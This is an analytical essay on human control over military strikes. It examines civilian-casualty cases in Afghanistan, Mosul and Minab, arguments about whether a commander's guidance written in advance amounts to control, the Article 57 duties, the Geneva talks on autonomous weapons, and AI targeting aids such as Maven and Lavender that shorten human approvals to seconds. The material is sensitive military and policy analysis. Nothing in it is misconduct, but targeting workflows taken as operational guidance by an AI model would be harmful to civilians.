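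In July 2007 the Americans and NATO announced changes: smaller bombs, delayed strikes where civilians might be at risk, and more house searches by Afghan troops. Civilian deaths from airstrikes fell from about 39 a month in the first seven months of the year to about ten a month in the last five, although the tonnage of bombs rose. The changes may have helped, but Human Rights Watch points out that the strikes had also moved to thinly populated mountains. In the first seven months of 2008, deaths rose again to 17 a month as the bombing intensified.

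### Mosul, 2016 to 2017: moving approval closer to the fighting

In the campaign against Islamic State, Iraqi requests for air support at first normally went through a strike cell, a headquarters team that reviewed the target and arranged approval. In December 2016, two months into the battle for Mosul, the commander of the American-led coalition, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive allowing some advisers with Iraqi units to call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, confirmed the change to the Associated Press in February 2017.

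American commanders denied that they had loosened the rules of engagement. They said the directive moved decisions to officers closer to the battle and left the duty to protect civilians unchanged. In an approval matrix, this would change who can approve a strike but none of the other columns. That is different from loosening the standard, but a different officer with different information can still reach a different decision under the same standard.

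The deadliest known coalition strike of the battle took place on 17 March 2017 in the Jadida district. Two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi troops from a house, and an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on it. The American military's investigation, released that May, found that at least 105 civilians had died. Residents disputed its conclusion that the bomb had set off explosives Islamic State had placed in the building. According to the investigators, neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops knew that people were sheltering inside, and bad weather had limited surveillance of the area for the previous two days.

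A casualty ceiling could not have stopped that strike, because the people who approved it did not know civilians were there. A strike cell would have had the same gap in surveillance. It might have asked for a delay or questioned whether two snipers justified attacking a house nobody had been able to watch, but there is no evidence that it would have.

Wider investigations found far more civilian deaths than the coalition acknowledged. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017). They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition reported. In December 2017 the Associated Press estimated that between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians had died in the battle for Mosul, at least 3,200 of them killed by coalition or Iraqi bombardment.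 At the time, the coalition had accepted responsibility for 326 deaths.

These figures are good evidence of undercounting, but weak evidence of how delegating strike approval affected the number of deaths. Khan and Gopal's sample included towns that Iraqi forces had retaken before the December directive. The Associated Press could not always distinguish deaths caused by coalition bombs from those caused by Iraqi artillery. In February 2017 the battle also moved into western Mosul, which was more densely built and full of trapped families, so deaths would probably have risen regardless of who approved the strikes. Isolating the effect of delegation would require using the coalition's own records to compare similar strikes in the same districts under both procedures.

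### Minab, 2026: a planned strike on an old description

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils.

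Officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told Bloomberg that the site was one of the targets recommended for the first day, so it was a deliberate target. The American military had for years recorded it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose naval arm was high on Central Command's list. If that had been true, the site would have fitted the commander's priorities.

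The description was about a decade out of date. The school building was once inside a military compound. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The school remained less than 100 yards from the naval installation. Images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

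An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected that database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that the targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images. The staff's images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the school without anyone recognizing it.

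Minab is an imperfect counter-example to the idea that planned strikes are the safe ones, because the last stage of planning was hurried even though the site had been on file for years. Officials said that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalize targets, and that some staff wrongly expected their AI-enabled targeting software to flag outdated information. They also said that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were customary but not required, and it is unclear from the Los Angeles Times account whether one would have exposed the mistake.

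The strike was based on years of paperwork but apparently little recent observation of the target. By contrast, observers in Afghanistan watched many planned targets shortly before the attack. Planning may have helped there more because the targets were watched than because the strikes were scheduled.

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, it said in October 2026 that the investigation was continuing, though officials had told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) still described the causes as undisclosed. Accounts of the inquiry therefore depend on anonymous officials, who may have reasons to stress staff cuts or software more than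 their own decisions.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the body behind the mission and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports.

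### Four types of failure

Some strikes go wrong because the staff apply a reasonable rule to a false belief. For example, an informant says that a general, who is a lawful and important target, is in a house when he is somewhere else. Stricter priorities or a more senior approver won't help unless somebody questions the informant. The Jadida strike is another example if one accepts the American investigators' account that the staff did not know about the families or the explosives.

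When the guidance sets criteria that are too loose, staff may report the facts correctly and still strike when they should not. For example, the guidance might accept a location accurate to 100 metres when the target is one house in a crowded street. A definition of hostile intent that lets troops bomb a threat that is not immediate is arguably too loose as well. A single wrong address may be bad luck, but 50 failures suggest that the standard of evidence was too low.

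Guidance can stay in force after the facts it was based on have changed. Minab is the clearest case. The correct information existed inside the American system but did not reach the list, which sets the case apart from an ordinary intelligence error. Target files, no-strike lists and standing approvals can all become outdated, and the danger grows the longer a force relies on them without checking them again.

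**Guidance not followed.** Staff skip or shorten a required step, as Central Command reportedly did with some casualty estimates in 2003. American and British planners in Afghanistan said that troops were usually told to withdraw without an airstrike if they could, but Human Rights Watch found cases in which forces bombed while pursuing insurgents. This type is the hardest to establish from outside. Because troops were only "usually" told to withdraw, an investigator without the full orders and the radio record cannot tell whether a unit broke its guidance or acted within it.

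## Whether judgment made in advance amounts to control

After a fast strike, two people may each seem to have controlled it. The operations-centre director approved it after a few minutes' thought. The commander who wrote the guidance had weeks, lawyers and a view of the whole campaign, but had never heard of the target. The case for saying that the commander controlled the strike has four premises:

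1. A person controls a strike if that person's reasons settle whether it happens.
2. A general judgment can settle the particular cases it describes.
3. The facts that the judgment relied on still hold at the strike.
4. The people who apply the judgment do so as its author intended.

Therefore whoever set the guidance controls the strike.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The first two concern what control is and what general judgments can do. The other two are claims about events, and they can be true of one strike and false of another under the same guidance. So the argument can show at most that advance guidance gives control over some strikes, those for which the last two premises are true.

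### The defenders' case

The defenders' ideas come mainly from the debate over autonomous weapons, whose critics fear that people will lose control if nobody approves each target. Ekelhof, whose research the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned, thinks participants in this debate look for control in too small a part of the process, because they treat selecting a target as something a weapon does in a moment. In NATO's process, selection starts when the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets, and it continues while analysts study, vet, validate, nominate and rank individual ones. She estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

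On this view, people exercise control throughout the targeting process, and asking only who pressed the button misses most of that control. Ekelhof doesn't claim that the process guarantees control, and she warns that careless use of autonomous technology could cause an unacceptable loss of it.

Mark Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concentrates on the last decision in that process through which a human can still influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this is the decision to pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them by itself, it is the decision to launch the platform, perhaps long before any tank appears.

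Whoever makes this decision has to consider the current situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, possible changes before it strikes, the quality of the intelligence, and the orders and law that apply. Anyone not convinced that the effects will stay within the limits should postpone or cancel the strike. Roorda concludes that a weapon need not be able to tell soldiers from civilians, because the law requires a certain result and people can secure it by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

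The Dutch government took a similar position. In 2015 two of its advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*, and the government broadly accepted their advice the next year. The advisory bodies held that people can keep meaningful control from within the "wider loop", in which they define the targets, choose the weapon, consider the likely civilian harm and decide to deploy the weapon, even if nobody can stop it after that.

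Ordinary weapons give some support to the view that judgment made in advance amounts to control. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, and nobody concludes that the crew has lost control by firing it. But a shell lands within a minute or two, on a place the crew chose. The comparison is weaker when more time passes between the decision and the strike, and when more of the choice of target is left open.

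Roorda's test also poses a problem for the four-premise argument. When a crew can still steer a falling bomb away from a launcher, the crew makes the last effective decision, and the commander's guidance only shapes it. On Roorda's account, the commander makes that decision only if nobody can step in afterwards. He also lists limiting the operations that lead to dynamic targeting as one way to reduce a decision-maker's uncertainty.

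### Do the commander's reasons settle the strike?

Suppose a commander orders a crew to bomb a house at nine tomorrow morning, whatever happens in the meantime. Her reasons determine whether the strike happens. But if a family moves in at eight, the crew will still bomb the house, even though she would consider the family a reason to stop. She caused the strike and is responsible for it, but she gave up control of it when she ordered the crew to go ahead regardless of new facts.

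In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, which apply to the whole system, including its people and procedures as well as its machines. One, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If new facts mean that those reasons count against a strike, it must not go ahead.

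The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Both conditions build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons.

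Tracking depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose two operations centres follow the same guidance and destroy the same launcher beside the same farmhouse. In one, an analyst keeps watching after the approval and can speak to the crew, so they would have stopped the attack if a bus had arrived. In the other, everyone turns to the next target as soon as the director approves. Only the first centre tracked the commander's reasons. A list of successful strikes doesn't show what the staff would have done if something had changed, so it is poor evidence of control.

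It is enough to require a response to changes that people could reasonably foresee. For a launcher beside a farmhouse, those include a bus appearing, a family returning and the launcher's crew running away. No staff could respond to every conceivable fact, such as a prisoner lying out of sight in the launcher's cab.

Tracing raises a different problem. A commander may raise a casualty ceiling to ten because her staff asked for it, without realizing that the estimate is an average and the actual toll could be far higher. She has then authorized strikes whose risks she doesn't understand. The knowledge can also be scattered. At Minab, an analyst's observation never reached the main targeting database, and it is possible that nobody who had a say in attacking the building understood what it had become.

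This is a difficulty for Ekelhof's view that control is spread across the whole process. Contributions from many people don't add up to control unless somebody puts the relevant ones together. Roorda can answer it more easily because he gives that task to the person who makes the last effective decision.

Neither condition requires control to belong to one person. A commander can control which strikes are available while a director controls whether each one goes ahead. So even if the argument succeeds, the director's judgment may still be necessary.

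The premise about reasons is plausible if it also requires that the commander's reasons can still stop the strike when foreseeable facts count against it, and that she understands what her guidance will do. Both requirements make the rest of the argument harder to defend.

### Can judging a type settle a particular case?

Some general judgments settle particular cases. A doctor may tell a nurse on Wednesday to give a patient a certain drug whenever his temperature passes 39 degrees. When it does on Thursday night, the doctor has already decided what should happen. Similarly, if a commander wants launchers destroyed because they can hit the capital, every working launcher within range gives her the same reason to attack. She would learn little more about a launcher's military value by seeing it, although she would learn who was near it.

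A sentry's standing order shows how judgment made in advance can fall short of control. Suppose an officer tells a sentry to fire at anyone who crosses a painted line. On the first night an enemy raider crosses, and the sentry shoots him. On the second night a child runs across after a ball, and on the third an enemy soldier crosses with his hands up. The order covers all three, but the officer gave it to keep raiders out, which is no reason to shoot the child or the surrendering soldier.

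The wording of the officer's order settles all these cases, but her reasons settle only the first. Because the argument defines control in terms of reasons, it needs her reasons to settle them all. The order is very clear, so this problem is different from vague wording, which is one difficulty with standards.

She can add exclusions for children, the wounded and anyone who surrenders. These help in the cases she thought of, but the sentry has to recognize them. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross explains how hard this can be. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle may look much like one preparing to lift it. Each exclusion that needs interpretation leaves more of the decision to the sentry.

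She can instead leave the order as it is and change the surroundings. With a high fence, lights and warning signs, hardly anyone except a raider would cross the line, so the description in the order would fit the reasons for it better and the sentry wouldn't have to interpret anything. The ICRC reports that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. This approach is less useful in dynamic targeting, because a force can rarely fence off the place where a launcher will appear.

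Now suppose a commander lets her director approve strikes on launchers with up to ten expected civilian deaths. The director correctly applies her guidance to a launcher with an estimate of nine. The nine are relief workers whose organization feeds half the province. To protect them, the commander would have refused the strike if she had seen the case.

Although her own reasons counted against this strike, she may have known that her director would sometimes approve strikes she would have refused, and accepted this because too many launchers would escape if he had to call her every time. Suppose she would disagree with one approval in ten. Over fifty strikes, she can expect about five that she would have refused. She controls the policy and roughly how often it departs from her own judgment, but not which five strikes those are. The director has to judge whether each of those five launchers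 is worth the lives the strike would take.

Her judgment on the day would not always be better, however. After an attack that killed her own soldiers, she might want to approve a strike that her guidance forbids. She wrote the guidance with time to think and advice from lawyers, partly to restrain herself and others at such moments. This is a good argument for advance limits but a weaker one for advance permissions, because deaths caused by a wrong permission are irreversible, while a wrong limit usually means losing a target the force might find again. The loss could be far worse if the target is a nuclear missile.

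A requirement to refer unusual cases upward would have saved the relief workers if the director had known who they were and seen why that mattered. Commanders can list some reasons for referral, such as the presence of aid convoys or foreign journalists. A general instruction to refer "anything unusual" covers more cases, but somebody has to notice them at the time of the strike.

### Do the facts still hold?

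An admiral gives a captain sealed orders, to be opened in a month, to sink the ships in a certain harbour where the enemy's navy is based. When the captain opens the orders, the warships have left and ferries full of refugees are tied up at the quay. The admiral named the harbour and his judgment was sound when he made it, but it fails because the facts have changed.

A captain who looks at the harbour and holds his fire disobeys the order but does what the admiral would have wanted. If he fires without looking, he is acting on reasons the admiral had a month ago, which no longer apply.

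In another version the warships are still there, and the captain sinks them. Whether the admiral controlled that attack depends on why he expected them to stay. He had good grounds if they were in dry dock with their hulls open, but he was lucky if he only hoped they would not sail. Even when the facts hold at the strike, whoever set the guidance controlled the attack only if they had good reason to believe those facts would hold.

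Guidance can expire, which limits how long people rely on old facts. How long it should last depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. After ten years, about 18 per cent of the entries would be wrong. To keep the share below 5 per cent, analysts would have to recheck the list about every two and a half years. Now suppose a lorry carrying troops has a 10 per cent chance each hour of returning to civilian work. The chance that its description is out of date would pass 5 per cent after about half an hour.

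These rates are invented, but the contrast is realistic. An expiry date that suits buildings would be far too late for lorries.

The law of war makes a related distinction between objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships, and objects that become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. A hotel, a bridge or a lorry can become a military objective in this way, and stop being one when circumstances change. The ICRC wants states to allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, with a complete ban on using them directly against people, whose status can change within seconds if they surrender or are wounded. It also cites a group of international lawyers who warned that sweeping classification in advance would cancel the duty to "continually validate" a target. This is another reason why, in fast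 strikes, advance judgment suits a launcher better than a lorry or an armed man at a checkpoint.

The ICRC also wants limits on the area and duration of an autonomous weapon's operation. An example shows why they matter. Suppose a commander approves attacks on any vehicle matching a certain profile on a road that carries 200 civilian vehicles an hour, and each civilian vehicle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by mistake. With the same profile, the chance of at least one false match is about 18 per cent in one hour and more than 99 per cent over a full day.

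### The duties in Article 57

Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out in Article 57 what attackers must do to spare civilians. The United States is not a party, although it accepts some of the protocol's rules as customary law. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack have three main duties:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection.
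- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to put civilians in the least danger.

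A commander who approves launchers as a type of target plausibly takes part in planning the later attacks, because she influences the choice of weapon and how much harm the director may accept. But she cannot verify that a particular vehicle is a launcher before anyone has found it. Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. Inspecting the vehicle may be feasible for the drone crew a month after she writes the guidance, so her work cannot discharge the crew's duty to verify the target.

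The duty to cancel or suspend is even harder to perform in advance, because it concerns what people learn after someone has decided to attack. Article 57 does not specify who has this duty. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty applies only to those who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. That is sensible, since nobody can be at fault for failing to stop a bomb they had no means of stopping, but a force could then avoid the duty by arranging for nobody to have such means.

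The phrase "becomes apparent" leaves a similar gap, because a bus can arrive unnoticed if everyone stops watching after the approval. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, which is best read to mean that a force should keep watching if it can. It is less clear whether the article obliges a force to choose a weapon that it can still redirect or call off.

#### What counts as one attack

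These duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The term could mean one bomb on one launcher or a week of strikes on all the launchers in a province. Under the wider reading, a commander might make one assessment before the week began and treat it as covering every strike.

According to the ICRC, some states hold that attackers must assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole and not only of its isolated parts. Applied too broadly, this would let useful strikes make up for a pointless one. Suppose a force expects to destroy 39 launchers, killing one civilian for each, and to kill twelve more in a strike on an empty supply lorry. The 51 deaths might seem defensible for so many launchers, but the strike on the lorry would not be defensible by itself.

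The ICRC proposes treating each engagement of a particular person or object by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that views on this differ. On this reading, the user must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

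If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, the duty to cancel or suspend it would seem to begin then too. A convoy of refugees that enters the area an hour later would be a change during the attack, and anyone able to stop the weapon would have to consider it.

#### Assessing strikes that nobody has yet found

A commander can sometimes assess unknown strikes in advance, but she has to assess the worst case. She needs to know the greatest civilian harm that any strike within her guidance could foreseeably cause and the smallest military advantage that any of them could bring. If that harm would not be excessive in relation to that advantage, every strike within her guidance passes the proportionality test. This may be easy to establish in an empty desert, where the greatest foreseeable harm is close to zero.

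In a town, the worst case could be a full apartment building beside a launcher that no longer works. No commander could justify that strike, so she would have to exclude the town, narrow the type of target or leave the assessment to somebody who can see the site. An ordinary casualty ceiling doesn't solve this, because it permits the same harm however small the military advantage.

The duty to minimize harm is even harder to meet in advance. Even if every possible strike would be proportionate, the best weapon, time and angle of attack depend on the site. A commander can require the smallest bomb that will work, but someone still has to determine which bomb that is for each strike. Advance assessment can therefore meet some of the duties for some strikes, but it can meet all of them only where there is almost nobody to protect.

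### Do people apply the guidance as intended?

In the last premise, applying the guidance "as intended" can mean following its words or following its author's purposes. On the first reading, the captain should have sunk the ferries and the sentry should have shot the child; on the second, both men should have held their fire. The second reading fits the premise about reasons much better, but it requires people at the strike who notice when the words no longer serve the purpose and who are free to refuse.

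As a case for relying on advance judgment alone, the argument's main weakness is that it still depends on judgment at the time of the strike wherever surprises are likely. In those settings, the commander's reasons govern the strike only because someone else can still see the target and act on those reasons.

People also misapply guidance in more ordinary ways. Ekelhof quotes a U.S. Air Force warning that staffs absorbed in their daily routine can lose sight of the objectives and fall into "blind target servicing". Training and clear explanations of intent reduce such errors, but a commander can correct them only if someone reports the results to her in time. That apparently did not happen with the strikes on Iraqi leaders.

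Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, call the Dutch wider-loop position too permissive. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they give human control three purposes. It should allow a person to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, ensure that someone can be held accountable if the attack breaks the law, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

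A commander who acts only in advance can perform the last two tasks to some extent. Investigators can hold her accountable for reckless guidance, and she made a moral decision about a type of target. But she is badly placed to prevent a malfunction or mistake a month after she signed the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want people to choose particular targets by default, and would allow weaker control only where states have agreed to an exception, for example for systems that defend against incoming missiles.

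Defenders of the wider loop can reply that a person at the end of the process may be tired, hurried or badly informed, and may add little to a careful plan. That is often true, and it is a reason to object to a final check that gives people no time or information. But it doesn't address facts that changed after the plan was made. People can respond to those changes only if they learn of them in time.

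The four premises come closest to all being true when a force attacks something like a warship far from other shipping, soon after a commander has approved such attacks. The target's description matches her reason for approving the attack, the target will not become civilian, and there is hardly anyone nearby to harm. For most strikes on land, the commander's control depends on other people, and she loses part of it if they stop looking at the target or can no longer refuse to strike.

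### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing a related question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text*, included an element on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

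During consultations on that phrase, the chair asked whether people could exercise such control more indirectly in some situations, for instance before a system selects and engages a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records the question. Answering yes would bring the text close to the Dutch position but leave states to argue over which situations qualify.

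The draft final report, which UNODA (the UN disarmament office) dates to 7 July 2026, was more specific. It required human judgement and control and listed practical measures for exercising them, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to keep that detail. It also asked governments to restore a provision from earlier drafts limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to add a ban on weapons that target people.

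The experts adopted their report by consensus in an overnight session on 4–5 September. In the last days, the wording became "control and human judgment", and the qualifier "context-appropriate" seems to have dropped out. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Other changes were more substantial. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version still affirms the need for human control and judgment but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those omissions matter for advance control in particular, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has no basis for judging its strikes beforehand. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous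 weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment, and that the text is not binding.

The chair also clarified which weapons the text covers, according to an unofficial transcript from the United Nations. If the people planning an attack have identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, they count as having chosen the targets. If they have chosen only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still fits the description of an autonomous weapon. That doesn't make the weapon unlawful, and the chair did not say that choosing a class gives people no control.

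At the same meeting, Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized beforehand. Russia went further at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and argued that each state should decide for itself what form control takes. The September consensus is therefore more on the text's wording than on its meaning.

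In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop".

The talks ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts may develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Until late 2028, the experts can keep discussing whether someone who set the target type, area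 and hours in advance has exercised the control their text requires.

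## When AI speeds up the last human approval

In American forces, a person can still refuse a strike even when software has done much of the work of finding the target and proposing how to strike it. In 2026 the Pentagon told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried, that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Having a human in the loop does not ensure that the person examines a proposal before approving it.

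*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the UN experts on autonomous weapons. The delegation thought that an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon, but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends, would exercise little judgment, if any. It added that people can also use automation to put their judgment into effect, which is close to the case for advance guidance.

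### What Maven shortens

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and the software company Palantir now supplies the much broader system that grew out of it. In a memo of 9 March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become an official programme with long-term funding, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, which draws on a Reuters report. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users that September.

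Officials describe Maven mainly as a way of putting many tools in one place. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Users can identify targets, compare possible responses and follow the results without switching programs. Some of the time saved comes simply from not having to copy coordinates from one screen to another. tportal describes a demonstration in which Stanley said the work he had just shown used to take hours. Newsmax describes a Pentagon official showing how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, evaluates the available forces and offers the commander options.

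These accounts suggest roughly the following division of work.

| Step | What the software can speed up | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching drone, satellite and radar data for vehicles or weapons stores | Whether a detection deserves attention |
| Fix | Bringing reports from several sensors together | What the object is, and whether the reports are independent |
| Track | Following the object | Whether its behaviour changes the case |
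| Target | Comparing weapons and drafting options | Whether the strike is lawful, permitted and worth the expected harm |
| Engage | Little that officials have described | Whether the target is still hostile |
| Assess | Recording the outcome in the same program | Whether the damage is enough, and whether to strike again |

Faster detection can make the later judgments harder. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells an incident from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. While most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost his right arm, said that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home and that both friends died. The U.S. military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven was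 right that there was a vehicle, but people misjudged what it was when they had to decide in the middle of a raid.

Combining data also affects the requirement for two independent sources. Under American doctrine revised in April 2026, AI is expected to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms, according to NDTV. If the same model interprets both a radar image and a drone video, it may mistake the same lorry for a launcher twice, and the agreement the approver sees will be weak evidence. But software that records where each report came from could reveal when an analyst has merely repeated someone else's.

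### Time saved and how the force uses it

The case of the launcher on the twelve-minute clock shows how software could give the approver more time. The staff needed four minutes to confirm the launcher and three to estimate civilian deaths. The director had one minute to decide, and the bomb landed at minute 9.

If software cuts the confirmation and the estimate to one minute each, the director has the file at minute 2. The fighter, which left at minute 1, still doesn't arrive until minute 7, so the director can think for five minutes and the bomb will land at minute 8, a minute earlier than before. He could ask about the farmhouse, have someone compare a smaller bomb or watch what the launcher's crew does.

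If the same software finds five launchers at once, each with a fighter six minutes away, the director again has five minutes but must divide them among five strikes. Each launcher gets one minute, as it did before the software arrived. Whether AI leaves more time for judgment therefore depends on how many extra targets the force decides to pursue and how many approvers it provides.

At least one unit used much of the time saved to sign off more targets. A targeting officer in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Katrina Manson, for her Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Signing off a target is not the same as ordering a strike, and some of the time saved may previously have gone to clerical work. But Manson also reported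 that the corps' human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, so the software's proposals still needed careful checking at that stage.

### The pace of the campaign against Iran

The American campaign that began on 28 February 2026 shows how many targets a force can strike while using such a system. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and settled at between 300 and 500 a day after the tenth day. Heinrichs, in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, gives a total of more than 13,000 in under six weeks, or at least 310 a day. By comparison, Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from airstrikes,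 puts the 2025 American campaign in Yemen at just under 20 a day.

A force that strikes 500 targets in a day strikes one every 173 seconds on average. At 300 a day, the interval is 288 seconds.

Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a target. A factory can finish a car every minute even if each car takes a day to build, because it builds many at once. If a staff takes four hours to move each target from detection to approval, a force striking 500 targets a day has about 83 in progress at any moment. Even at ten minutes per target, approvals would take only 5,000 minutes of officers' time a day, which four officers on duty at all times could handle if the work arrived at a steady rate.

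Cancian and Park say that the first day's strikes also drew on Central Command's long-standing target list, so staffs had prepared many of the targets long before. They think the rate of adding targets probably fell once that list ran out, because staffs have to identify each new target, validate it and plan the attack. Aircraft also needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The busiest day may therefore have required less new judgment per target than the slower weeks that followed. But old target files also need checking, as the strike on the school at Minab on that first day shows.

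The pace alone doesn't show whether approvals were hasty or careful. One would also need to know how many people approved strikes, how the targets were divided among them and how many targets were new. Maven's contribution is just as unclear. According to tportal, Reuters reported that American forces used Maven in thousands of strikes on Iran, and Newsmax assumes that Maven's speed played a central role. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed.

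### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known claim about very short approvals concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in +972 in 2024. According to his sources, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to rely on the system's lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man.

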